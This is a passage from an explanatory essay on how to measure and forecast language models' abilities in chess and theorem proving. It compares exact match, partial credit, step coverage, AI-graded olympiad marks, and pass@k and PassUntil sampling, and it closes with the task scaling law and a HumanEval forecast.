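| 1.3 billion | 0.43% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.77% |
| 30 billion | 1.29% |
| 120 billion | 3.03% |

That was the best result for any language model at the time. But in a position with 35 legal moves, one of which is checkmate, a program that knows only the rules and picks a legal move at random would find the checkmate 2.9% of the time. The checkmate rate alone doesn't show whether the largest Galactica model was doing something similar, or whether it played many illegal moves and occasionally found a checkmate by more than luck.

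The same arithmetic shows how legality could mislead a forecaster. If larger and larger models raised their share of legal moves from 10% to 100% but chose blindly among them, their checkmate rate would rise from 0.3% to 2.9%, in proportion to legality. Legality could then rise no further, but almost all of the improvement in finding checkmates would still be to come. The forecaster could not predict that improvement from the legality curve, whether it came gradually or suddenly.

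*Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) measured the two abilities separately, on 1,000 problems, for models with 28 million and 125 million parameters. But it tracked how the abilities changed with the number of training examples, and it also accepted moves that gave check but not checkmate, so it doesn't settle how legality relates to checkmate across model sizes.

In formal proofs, the equivalent of a legal move is text that the software can parse. In the 2017 experiments on simple logic, the networks produced between 983 and 991 parsable outputs per test, but only 430 to 515 correct proofs. Depending on how the networks were trained, the number of correct proofs varied by about a fifth, while the number of parsable outputs varied by less than 1%.

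Chess benchmarks still use exact match. The research group Epoch AI uses a chess engine to select positions that have a single best move, then compares a model's move with an answer key. Selecting positions this way justifies using a single reference answer. The same method can't work for theorems, because even a theorem with only one known argument has many valid write-ups.

### Is partial credit arbitrary?

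Wei defended exact match partly because users want the exact answer to a sum. He also writes that benchmarks are in effect an optimisation target for researchers, so they should reward the behaviour that people want. A field that rewarded near misses might end up with models that get closer to the right answer without reaching it. In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues compared several metrics on some tasks but left two tasks out of the comparison. One was unscrambling the letters of a word, for which they considered exact match the only sensible metric, because scores like BLEU give credit for whole words and the task is about letters.

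The other half of his argument, that any scheme of partial credit would be arbitrary, is easier to dispute. Exact match may be popular because it is easy to apply and because an examiner marking a student's paper can't see how much probability the student gave to each answer. With a language model those probabilities are often available, and someone who had never heard of emergence might well record them. For addition, it is natural to ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third, which is how Sanmi Koyejo, the senior member of the Stanford group, described their approach in speaking to Quanta Magazine.

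It also matters whether researchers choose the metric before or after seeing the results. With dozens of metrics available, someone who has already seen the results can probably find one that makes a given jump disappear. But a researcher could commit now to edit distance and the Brier score, and predict that progress on future benchmarks will look smooth under both. If that prediction failed, it would count against the mirage argument.

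This reply seems to succeed against the charge of arbitrariness. For proofs it doesn't get us far, because the trouble with edit distance there has nothing to do with when someone chose it. Attempt C would still get nearly full marks, and proof B would still get almost none. (Credit for correct steps, as opposed to similar text, is a different proposal and needs its own assessment.)

### Can a smooth score predict success?

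As Wei accepts, a surrogate metric doesn't have to measure what people want, as long as it predicts it. He writes that finding a smooth surrogate would be very significant if it made a pass/fail score predictable, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one. He suggests a two-stage test that uses small models to predict a large model's loss, then converts the predicted loss into an exact-match score. The first stage usually works well, although he also shows a task where the loss itself has a kink. Most of the difficulty is in the second stage.

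The mirage paper doesn't address this second stage. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

Word unscrambling is a simple test case because each puzzle has a definite answer from which to measure edit distance. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance on this task improved steadily with scale at first and then levelled off. It correlated only weakly with exact match and hardly distinguished easy puzzles from hard ones. The paper also concluded that converting another smooth score back into exact match would be too noisy, even if that score could be forecast precisely.

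Multiple-choice questions look easier still. A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer and Koyejo studied them with a larger group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They followed individual questions from 12 benchmarks through five families of models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They started with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could write and converted it into accuracy in stages. At each stage, they measured how closely each question's score followed training compute.

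On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions initially had a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, and it fell further when they converted to accuracy. The Brier score, which had made jumps disappear in the mirage paper, restored little or none of the correlation.

The cause was the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to the right answer out of four. It is right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. The probability of the right answer therefore isn't enough to tell whether the model is right. These effects don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on whether a wrong option beats the right one on each question. The probabilities of right and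 wrong options tended to rise together with compute, which suggests that researchers might be able to forecast both. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

The probability a model assigns to a reference proof leaves out other correct proofs, which add to the model's chance of success. Multiple-choice questions have nearly the opposite problem, because the probability of the right answer does not show how probable the competing wrong answers are. In both cases, even a perfect forecast of how the reference answer's probability will grow does not determine the pass rate.

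More recent work has had better results by no longer assuming that one particular score represents success. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed an expert's written solution through a model and record what the model predicts at each token, without having it solve anything. They combine ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the prediction was, with eight ways to weight the tokens, which gives 80 metrics. They look for metrics, or combinations of metrics, that correlate with measured success.

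In the first experiment, they ranked 18 models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They fitted a formula on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The formula's ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.33 for a weighted version of the loss on the expert solutions. The best single metric had a correlation of only 0.54, so most of the gain came from combining several metrics.

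This was a demanding test of how well the formula handles new tasks. It was an easier test for new models, because each time the researchers fitted the formula on a random 60% of the models and then scored it on all 18, including those used for fitting. A ranking also doesn't show how often any model will succeed.

Another experiment comes closer to what Wei asked for. Patel and colleagues took one 7-billion-parameter model, fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The average errors were:

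| Forecast based on | Average error in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proxy metric | 2.4 percentage points |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 percentage points |
| Training steps alone | 5.5 percentage points |

Results on individual benchmarks vary a lot around the average. The proxy metric gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, but on one of the others it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from training steps was almost exact. The experiment covers a single training run, and the researchers say they haven't shown that such forecasts work on hard reasoning tasks. They add that no single metric was best in every setting. They also cite a 2025 study in which Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

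So the answer to Wei's question is partly yes for multiple-choice tests. That answer comes from metrics computed on a reference text. Patel and colleagues use closeness to the expert's text to compare models, not to decide whether a particular answer is correct, and they check the comparison against real results. Models that follow expert reasoning well may also tend to solve problems, in the same way that a large vocabulary may go with good essays without making any particular essay good.

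Researchers would have to show separately that closeness to a reference answer tracks whether a proof is valid, because success on related tasks can be a poor guide to validity. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compared models on problems that ask for both a final answer and a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 got the final answer right about equally often, but they differed considerably in how often their proofs were valid. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

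A surrogate for theorem proving would need to meet two requirements. The first is to treat equivalent proofs alike. Nikolaou's three versions of Euclid's proof have 74, 94 and 119 parts, and a checker accepts all of them, so the score shouldn't depend on which one a benchmark's author wrote down. An easy test is to replace Euclid's proof with Furstenberg's as the reference. If that changes which model looks better, the score at least partly measures familiarity with a text.

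The surrogate must also predict the success of models that were not used to fit it. Researchers would fit the relationship on weaker models, use it unchanged to forecast how many theorems a stronger model will prove, and then count the proofs that a checker accepts. The forecast should be more accurate than one based on compute alone, since almost any score that improves with scale will correlate with success to some extent. None of the benchmarks that Patel and colleagues used requires a proof, so we can't yet judge from their error figures how well this would work for theorems.

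## What partial credit for proofs measures

Attempt C didn't prove that n² + n is even, but its opening line, n² + n = n(n + 1), was correct and would be useful in a real proof. Many examiners would give it a mark or two. This kind of credit depends on whether the steps are right, not on how they are worded, so proof B would get full marks whatever the reference solution looked like.

There are two main ways to give partial credit for a proof. A marker can read the whole attempt and grade it, often on a scale from 0 to 7. Or researchers can cut a known proof into steps and ask a model to prove each one separately, giving it all the earlier steps to build on. The share of steps it proves is its step coverage. A student has to find the start of a route to the theorem to get 3 out of 7 from a marker, but a model can prove three steps out of seven without finding any of the route, because the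 researchers give it each step as a goal.

### Marks from 0 to 7

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, marks each of its six problems from 0 to 7, and many other contests do the same. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants had to show that any polynomial with certain properties has a root that is not a real number. The scheme gives:

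- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials must lack the same power of x
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial lacks two consecutive powers of x
- 2 points for proving that a polynomial with such a gap can't have only distinct real roots

An attempt that stops after the second item gets at most 3. Working through examples or merely stating theorems earns nothing.

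Markers rarely use the middle of the scale. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2025) and *Team Score Distribution* (2026) each list the marks of one team that finished 38th. ELMO (2024), ELMO (2025) and ELMO (2026) give every mark from three years of a contest at a US olympiad training camp.

| Mark | Two IMO teams, 2025 and 2026 | All ELMO contestants, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 294 |
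| 1 | 13 | 97 |
| 2 | 5 | 56 |
| 3 | 0 | 17 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | 203 |
| **Total** | **72** | **696** |

About 70% of the marks in each column are 0 or 7, and most of the rest are 1 or 2. The IMO column is a small sample, since IMO's *Results* lists 630 contestants for 2025 alone, but the much larger ELMO column shows the same pattern.

The 0–7 scale is less continuous than it looks. Complete solutions account for 78% of all the points in the ELMO column, so the average mark on a problem is mostly a rescaled count of the people who solved it. If that count jumped, the average usually would too. One exception is the second problem in 2026, on which only 8 of 37 contestants got full marks, 13 got 2 points, and a dozen got 3 or 6.

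It isn't clear how much of the pile-up of scores comes from the mathematics and how much from marking habits. Perhaps many olympiad problems depend on one hard idea, and most people who find it can finish the proof. But the markers who worked with Ma and colleagues treated scores of 1 to 3 as partial progress and 4 to 6 as nearly complete, which leaves no obvious score for half a proof.

Marks for AI-written proofs cluster in the same way. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected 385 AI solutions to olympiad problems from MathArena, a website that publishes marks by human judges. So many solutions scored 0 that the researchers kept only about one in seven of those.

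### How far to trust the marks

IMO markers decide scores partly by discussion. vEnhance, a blogger who helped to mark the 2025 contest, recalls a briefing where markers were told to work with others towards a consistent score. Research on AI proofs needs a faster way of marking, and reliability then becomes a problem.

Ma and colleagues asked five people with strong competition records to mark 435 proofs by three AI models, covering 145 problems from six contests. Two or more of them marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time. They worked from marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written after reading the official solutions. The experts judged about 85% of these schemes reasonable and high-quality.

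Two experts who reviewed the schemes during development complained most about credit for just stating a lemma, definition or formula. Many schemes gave points for the statement even if the solver didn't prove it or show why it mattered. A model that had only learned which lemmas tend to go with which problems could have earned these points. A graph of the points might then appear to show steady progress in proving when the models had mostly improved at recalling names.

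The same experts noticed that the AI-written marking schemes tended to favour the official solution. For one problem, the contest's own scheme gave points for any justified bound, and more for stronger ones. The AI-written scheme instead gave points for the steps of the official solution, so a contestant who reached a weaker bound by an unexpected method could lose credit. Ma and colleagues revised their instructions to the model in response to feedback and told the experts who marked the proofs to credit valid alternatives.

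ProofGrader, the best AI grader tested, takes the median of five marks from OpenAI's o3, which reads the official solution and the marking scheme each time. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It marked 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low.

ProofGrader's generous marks often went to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme but depended on a false claim. Some of its harsh marks went to models that had tried a wrong approach, started again and found a valid proof. Human markers graded the final argument, while ProofGrader also counted the early mistakes and sometimes gave a complete proof close to 0.

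The marks also depend on who wrote the scheme. When Gemini wrote new schemes from the same instructions, the average error of a single o3 reading rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points, although the proofs and the experts' marks were the same.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that partial progress is the hardest thing for an AI to grade. They first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the problem and the solution. On the MathArena solutions, its marks were off by an average of 2.3 points, while giving every solution the average mark would have been off by 1.9. It almost never gave less than 3, yet it distinguished solutions worth 6 or 7 from the others quite well. So even for proofs in prose, the model was better at judging whether a proof was complete than how far an incomplete one had got. When it had reference solutions and built a marking scheme from them, its average error fell to about 1.3 points.

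These errors could make an abrupt change look much gentler on a graph of emergence, because they vary with the quality of the proof. Ma and colleagues found that o3, without a reference solution or marking scheme, gave weak proofs about 1.7 points too many. It gave strong proofs about 0.8 points fewer than it did with those documents. Suppose a new model's typical proof deserves a 6 and its predecessor's deserved a 1. A grader with these biases would record a rise from about 2.7 to about 5.2, half the true improvement.

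Graded marks contain information that a pass/fail verdict lacks. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different graders to choose the best one. Experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for the choices of an o3 grader that could only call a proof correct or incorrect. Choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. This makes graded marks attractive as a reward in training. But the experiment measured average marks, so it doesn't show how many more of the chosen proofs were complete.

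### Proving the steps one at a time

Step coverage does not need a human marker, because software can check each step. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) divides textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises from B. P. Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis* into 26,116 steps, with a median of 7 per exercise. Each step is a small Lean theorem whose assumptions are the facts established so far and whose conclusion is the next claim. A model can use the earlier facts even if it could not have proved them.

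The researchers also turned each exercise into a single theorem, without the intermediate steps. Models had eight attempts at each step and at each theorem, with at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. A step or theorem counted as proved if Lean accepted at least one attempt.

Coverage depends partly on how finely a solution is divided into steps. If a solution says that a < b < c, the software turns this into three steps, a < b, b < c and a < c, although the last follows immediately from the other two. Standard Lean commands that search for routine proofs can prove 11% of all the steps. Dividing the solutions more finely would probably raise every model's coverage without making any model better.

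The share of steps proved depends on the formal language too. Xie and colleagues also wrote the steps in their own small language, which has 18 commands. An automatic solver and an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol together proved 30% of the 26,116 steps in that language. The same model proved 88% of a smaller sample in Lean.

Xie and colleagues compared eight models on that sample, which has 280 steps, each from a different exercise. Five are general-purpose models, and the last three in the table are much smaller models that specialise in writing Lean proofs. The middle column applies the compounding formula p^L, where p is the share of steps proved and L = 7.

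| Model | Steps proved | Theorems predicted by p⁷ | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.86% | 40% | 21.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.86% | 40% | 13.93% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.07% | 23% | 8.93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.50% | 6% | 5.00% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.00% | 5% | 3.21% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39.64% | 0.15% | 5.71% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 39.29% | 0.14% | 7.14% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35.71% | 0.07% | 4.29% |

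GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 246 of the 280 steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved 60 of the theorems and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 39. GLM-5.2 proved more steps than Goedel-Prover (182 to 110) but fewer theorems (9 to 20). The differences of 21 and 11 theorems are only a little larger than chance would usually produce, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

### Why the compounding formula misses in both directions

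For the two strongest models, the formula predicts about two to three times as many theorems as they proved. One reason is that to prove a whole theorem, a model has to choose the intermediate claims, put them in a workable order, and make the pieces fit together. When it proves a single step, somebody else has already chosen and ordered the claims. The model also got fewer attempts at the whole proof, only eight for an exercise with seven steps, compared with 56 at the individual steps. And the whole proof had to fit into the same 8,192 tokens as a single step.

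The average also hides hard steps, which could explain some of the shortfall. All five general-purpose models proved at least 97% of the steps whose reference proofs take one or two lines. For steps with reference proofs of 16 lines or more, the rate ranged from 66% for Claude Opus 4.8 down to 11% for GLM-5.2. If an exercise had six steps that a model proves 97.5% of the time and one that it proves 30% of the time, the model's average would be 87.86%, the same as that of the two leading models. Its chance of proving all seven steps would be 26%, compared with 40% if it proved every step at the average rate.

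Hard steps don't seem to explain the difference between the two leaders, though. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the longest steps (66% to 60%) but proved fewer theorems. More likely, GPT-5.6 Sol was better at assembling proofs or at fitting them into the token limit.

For Goedel-Prover, the formula errs in the opposite direction, predicting only about a fiftieth as many theorems as the model proved. The likely reason is that exercises vary in difficulty and easy steps tend to occur together. Suppose Goedel-Prover could prove 95% of the steps in 6% of the exercises and 36% of the steps in the rest. Its overall coverage would be about 39.5%, close to the real figure. With seven steps per exercise, it would prove about 4% of the theorems, nearly all of them from the easy group. Exercises with few steps add to the effect. If one exercise in ten had only two steps, the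 prediction would rise by about 1.5 percentage points.

A model can also prove a theorem without following the textbook. In the full set of 3,015 exercises, Goedel-Prover failed to prove about a quarter of the textbook's steps even when it had proved the theorem. If its proofs had depended on those steps, it would probably have proved nearly all of them. It must often have proved the theorem another way, or used one of Lean's automatic commands in place of several textbook steps.

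The choice of L = 7 is a weak point in this comparison because 7 is the median for the full set, and the 280 exercises may have a different median. Xie and colleagues drew the sample by picking steps, so exercises with more steps were more likely to be picked, which suggests that the sampled exercises tend to be longer than those in the full set. But Goedel-Prover proved 7.14% of the theorems in the sample and only 4.28% in the full set, so the sample doesn't look harder overall.

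But no other value of L would make the formula fit all three models. To match the number of theorems each model proved, L would have to be about 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3 for Goedel-Prover, even though they all faced the same exercises. Two of the models had equal step coverage, so the formula predicts the same result for both whatever the length, but one proved 21 more theorems than the other.

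### Coverage is higher where the theorem is proved

The disagreements in the table shouldn't obscure the fact that steps and theorems are related. Xie and colleagues checked this for the three specialised models on the full set:

| Model | Average coverage where it proved the theorem | Average coverage where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 76% | 28% |
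| Kimina-Prover | 79% | 26% |

This large difference would be hard to explain if step coverage were unrelated to proving theorems. The two measures also rank the models in largely the same order. Among the five general-purpose models, no model ranked above another on steps but below it on theorems. The three specialised models ranked in the same order on both measures in the full set. The clear reversals are between a general-purpose model and a specialised one.

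High coverage still isn't a good sign that a model can prove a particular theorem. The percentages imply that Goedel-Prover proved 129 theorems in the full set. In another 144 exercises, it proved at least three quarters of the steps but not the theorem. So the theorem went unproved in more than half of the exercises with coverage that high.

Part of the association may also come from differences in difficulty between exercises rather than from the model. An easy exercise tends to have easy steps and an easy theorem, so coverage and success would be correlated across exercises even if better coverage didn't help a model finish a proof. Testing whether coverage predicts a model's future success would require tracking coverage from weaker to stronger models on the same exercises.

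### When partial credit and complete proofs disagree

A benchmark of research mathematics shows a similar disagreement when a marker gives the credit. In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 51 published results, mostly about optimisation, from 24 applied mathematics papers. They compared six ways of using GPT-5.6 Sol to prove these results. The simplest is to ask directly for a proof, and self-check prompting also has the model check its work. The other four, including the researchers' own system, PACE, divide the work among several stages or agents.

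An AI reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, marked each proof against 6 to 17 hidden checkpoints, whose weights add up to 100. Each checkpoint has three claims, and the reviewer graded every claim from 0 to 4. If a claim depended on something the proof hadn't fully established, the scoring rules limited that claim's grade. The reviewer separately decided whether the whole proof was complete.

| System | Partial credit, out of 100 | Weight of checkpoints fully proved | Complete proofs, out of 51 |
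|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 75.16 | 60.75% | 20 |
| Iteris | 68.05 | 50.78% | 17 |
| Rethlas | 67.33 | 49.37% | 16 |
| QED | 62.22 | 41.49% | 9 |
| Self-check prompting | 60.87 | 44.08% | 14 |
| Direct prompting | 59.25 | 41.02% | 11 |

The rankings by partial credit and by complete proofs have the same top three systems, but QED is fourth on partial credit and last on complete proofs. QED scored higher than self-check prompting on partial credit (62.22 versus 60.87) but completed fewer of the proofs (17.65% versus 27.45%).

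The marks for individual theorems show how this happened. Both systems got full marks on the same eight theorems. QED alone got full marks on one other, and self-check prompting alone on six others. On the 36 theorems that neither finished, QED averaged about 53 points and self-check prompting about 46, so QED's lead came from writing better unfinished proofs. A system can thus earn more partial credit while completing fewer proofs. This doesn't establish that self-check prompting is better at proving theorems, because with so few theorems, a split of six to one would happen by chance about one time in eight.

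Miao and colleagues give a simpler illustration, in which a proof has four equally weighted, independent checkpoints. One attempt fully proves two of them and does nothing on the others. Another gets half the available grade on all four because each part of its argument is missing a necessary piece. Both score 50, but only the first has established results that somebody else could rely on. The table's middle column distinguishes such attempts by counting only checkpoints with a full grade, and on that measure self-check prompting is ahead of QED.

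The benchmark handles the bias towards the official route sensibly, at least for complete proofs. If the published proof goes from A to B to C, and an attempt gets from A to C through another result D, the reviewer can call it complete even though it never proves B. Partial marks still depend mainly on the registered checkpoints, with some allowance for alternatives. One AI model did all the marking, which is a concern given how badly AI graders can judge partial progress, but experts who re-examined some of the proofs didn't change any scores.

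### A different ability from proving theorems

Step coverage seems to measure a real ability, that of filling a gap in an argument somebody else has laid out. A mathematician who has planned a proof and wants to write it in Lean might need exactly this, and for them GPT-5.6 Sol's 88% would be a better guide than its 21%.

The percentage of steps proved is misleading when people read it as a measure of how close a model is to proving whole theorems. On exercises about functions and limits, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 95% of the sampled steps and 22 of the 40 theorems. On exercises about indefinite and definite integrals, it proved 90% of the steps but only 1 of the 40 theorems.

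Marks from 0 to 7 come closer to measuring the ability to prove theorems, because the solver has to find the steps. They have different weaknesses: they depend on the marking scheme, AI graders tend to give poor attempts too many marks, and real contestants' marks cluster so heavily at the ends of the scale that the average adds less information to the pass rate than one might hope.

Partial credit is most useful when the complete-proof rate is zero. Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 proved none of the 40 integral theorems, but they proved 90%, 77.5% and 72.5% of the sampled steps, respectively. Step coverage thus shows a relevant difference between models that all score zero on complete proofs. If a later model suddenly began to prove these theorems, we would have some reason to doubt that the ability was entirely new.

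We still couldn't have predicted when the ability would emerge. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same coverage on integrals, and neither proved more than one theorem. Coverage can rise by only another ten percentage points, while almost all of the improvement in proving the theorems is still to come. Legal moves in chess had the same limitation as a way to predict checkmates.

The relationship between step coverage and the complete-proof rate also depends on the kind of model. Among the general-purpose models, the complete-proof rate fell to about 3% at a coverage of 65%, so a forecaster who had studied only those models would have expected almost no complete proofs from a model at 39%. Goedel-Prover had a complete-proof rate of 7% at that coverage. Step coverage may therefore be a reasonable surrogate for comparing successive models of one kind, but a new training method could change how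 many complete proofs go with a given coverage. A smooth rise in coverage also doesn't show that the complete-proof rate rose smoothly.

People who build theorem provers already measure partial progress separately from success. *IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving inequalities that scores each unfinished proof between 0 and 1, based partly on how many of its open goals the latest step has resolved. The system uses these scores to decide which attempt to continue, but counts a problem as solved only when Lean accepts a complete proof of the original theorem.

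## Measuring the chance of success by repeated sampling

Repeated sampling gives a smooth score while still requiring a complete proof, whereas partial credit gives one by measuring an easier task. Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, it can write a different proof each time it runs. Researchers can collect thousands of attempts at one theorem and check each with Lean. Each attempt still either passes or fails, but the share that pass estimates the model's probability of success.

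Schaeffer and colleagues did something similar when they kept exact match as the metric and tested GPT-3 on more arithmetic problems. Making more attempts at each theorem suits theorem proving better than adding theorems, because hard theorems are more difficult to produce than arithmetic problems.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails all 100 of its attempts to prove a theorem. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so at 95% confidence the failures are compatible with any success rate from 0 to about 3%. After n straight failures, the upper limit is about 3/n, which *Missing data as data* calls the rule of three.

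| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success probability |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

(The 17% is an exact figure, since the rule is too rough for so few attempts.)

The upper limit on a model's probability of success is much tighter for a benchmark's average than for any one theorem in it. *MathlibLemma* (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 16 attempts at each of 4,028 Lean theorems, and the model proved 13 of them, or 0.32%. For any one of the other 4,015, the 16 failures are compatible with a success probability of 17%. But if 17% were typical, the model would have proved about 95% of the theorems, so the average must be far lower.

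### The pass@k estimator

If a model's success probability on a problem is p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeeded:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeeded and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them include neither success. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

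Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates the chance of success on average, because an unlucky set of attempts lowers the result by more than an equally lucky set raises it. Their own formula needs at least k attempts, and they used 200 for values of k up to 100.

They also give the success probabilities of their largest model on three programming problems, which show how the choice of k changes the picture:

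| Success probability | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 39% |

At k = 100, the first two problems look equally easy, but the model's small chance of solving the third, which it would almost always fail in a single attempt, becomes detectable. A larger k therefore makes it easier to compare models on problems they rarely solve, but harder to compare them on the rest.

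The success probability also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100, because variety helps only when there are many attempts. When each was measured at its best temperature, pass@1 and pass@100 both rose smoothly with model size.

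### Sampling until something passes

A fixed number of attempts is more than easy problems need and too few for hard ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed PassUntil, which keeps sampling until r attempts have succeeded. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success probability is r/K. For example, if r is 2 and K is 1,000, the estimate is 0.2%.

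This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of p that makes the observed result most probable. The last of the K attempts must be a success, and the other r − 1 successes can fall anywhere among the first K − 1 attempts, so

probability of the result = C(K − 1, r − 1) × p^r × (1 − p)^(K − r)

The best p is where the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero. This gives r/p = (K − r)/(1 − p), so p = r/K.

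A maximum-likelihood estimate can still be wrong on average. If r = 1 and the true rate is 1%, the model will occasionally succeed on its first attempt, which gives an estimate of 100%, and over many repetitions the estimates average 4.7%. With r = 2 they average 1.9%. Hu and colleagues say they set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computation. That would be a concern if they had done so everywhere, but they probably used a fixed number of attempts for individual programming problems, because the success rates they print for those are all whole multiples of 1/1,600.

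The "infinite resolution" of the title is theoretical, because the researchers gave up after 10,000 attempts on programming problems and 100,000 on other tasks.

### The task scaling law

Hu and colleagues then asked what curve the success probability should follow as models grow. They start from the scaling law for loss, applied to each token of a correct answer:

loss on token i = c_i × N^(−α) + L_i

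N is the number of parameters, α is positive this time, and L_i is the part of the loss that no model could remove. They make three simplifying assumptions: one correct answer is much more probable than all the others, L_i is 0 for its tokens, and the loss on every token falls at the same rate α. Multiplying the token probabilities together then gives

success probability = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c is the sum of the c_i. This is the mirage paper's formula in different notation. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again turns it into a straight line:

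log(−log(success probability)) = log c − α × log N

If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in size halves −log(success probability). If a model has a success probability of 0.01%, models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger would have probabilities of 1%, 10% and 32%. The smallest model would almost certainly score zero on a benchmark with one attempt at each of 100 problems, but we can use its 0.01% and the line to forecast the larger models' success probabilities.

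The assumption of one dominant answer fits theorems poorly, because they have many valid proofs. Hu and colleagues give multiple solutions as a reason to sample attempts instead of computing the probability of a reference answer. The derivation therefore makes the straight line plausible, but only an experiment can show whether a given task follows it.

### The HumanEval forecast

A 2023 study trained two series of seven models each, with 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. One series was trained on code alone and the other on code and ordinary text. The study forecast the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model in each series from measurements of the six smaller ones, then compared the forecast with the actual rate. The tasks were HumanEval, a set of programming problems by Chen and colleagues, and two from BIG-Bench. Date Understanding consists of questions about dates, and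 Emoji Movie involves naming the film that a row of emojis describes.

| Task and training data | Measured rate | Simple fit | Closer fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 0.05987 |
| HumanEval, code and text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 0.04402 |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 0.00352 |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | 0.003112 |

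The simple fit averages the success rate over all the problems and draws one line through the averages. The closer fit draws a line for each problem and averages the forecasts. This helps because success rates start to rise steeply at different model sizes on different problems, and an average mostly reflects the problems where the rate is already high. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the rate at 1.5 billion was only 0.8%.

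But a line can't be fitted to a problem with too few non-zero success rates. For such problems, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference answers instead. They used easier problems to learn how loss relates to success, forecast the larger model's loss on each hard problem, and converted that into a success rate. The figure of 0.05987 therefore depends partly on closeness to a reference answer, although the researchers calibrated that closeness against real success rates. The simple fit is a purer test of the scaling law because it uses only pass/fail results, and its prediction was about 9% too high.

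The near-perfect match was also partly luck. Even with 10,000 attempts at every problem, random variation in the measured rate would be a few tenths of a percent, several times the 0.05% gap between forecast and measurement. On Emoji Movie, the closer fit was 19% too high, while the simple fit was off by only 9%. The forecast also covered only an increase from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, a factor of 1.6, and none of the tasks was a proof.

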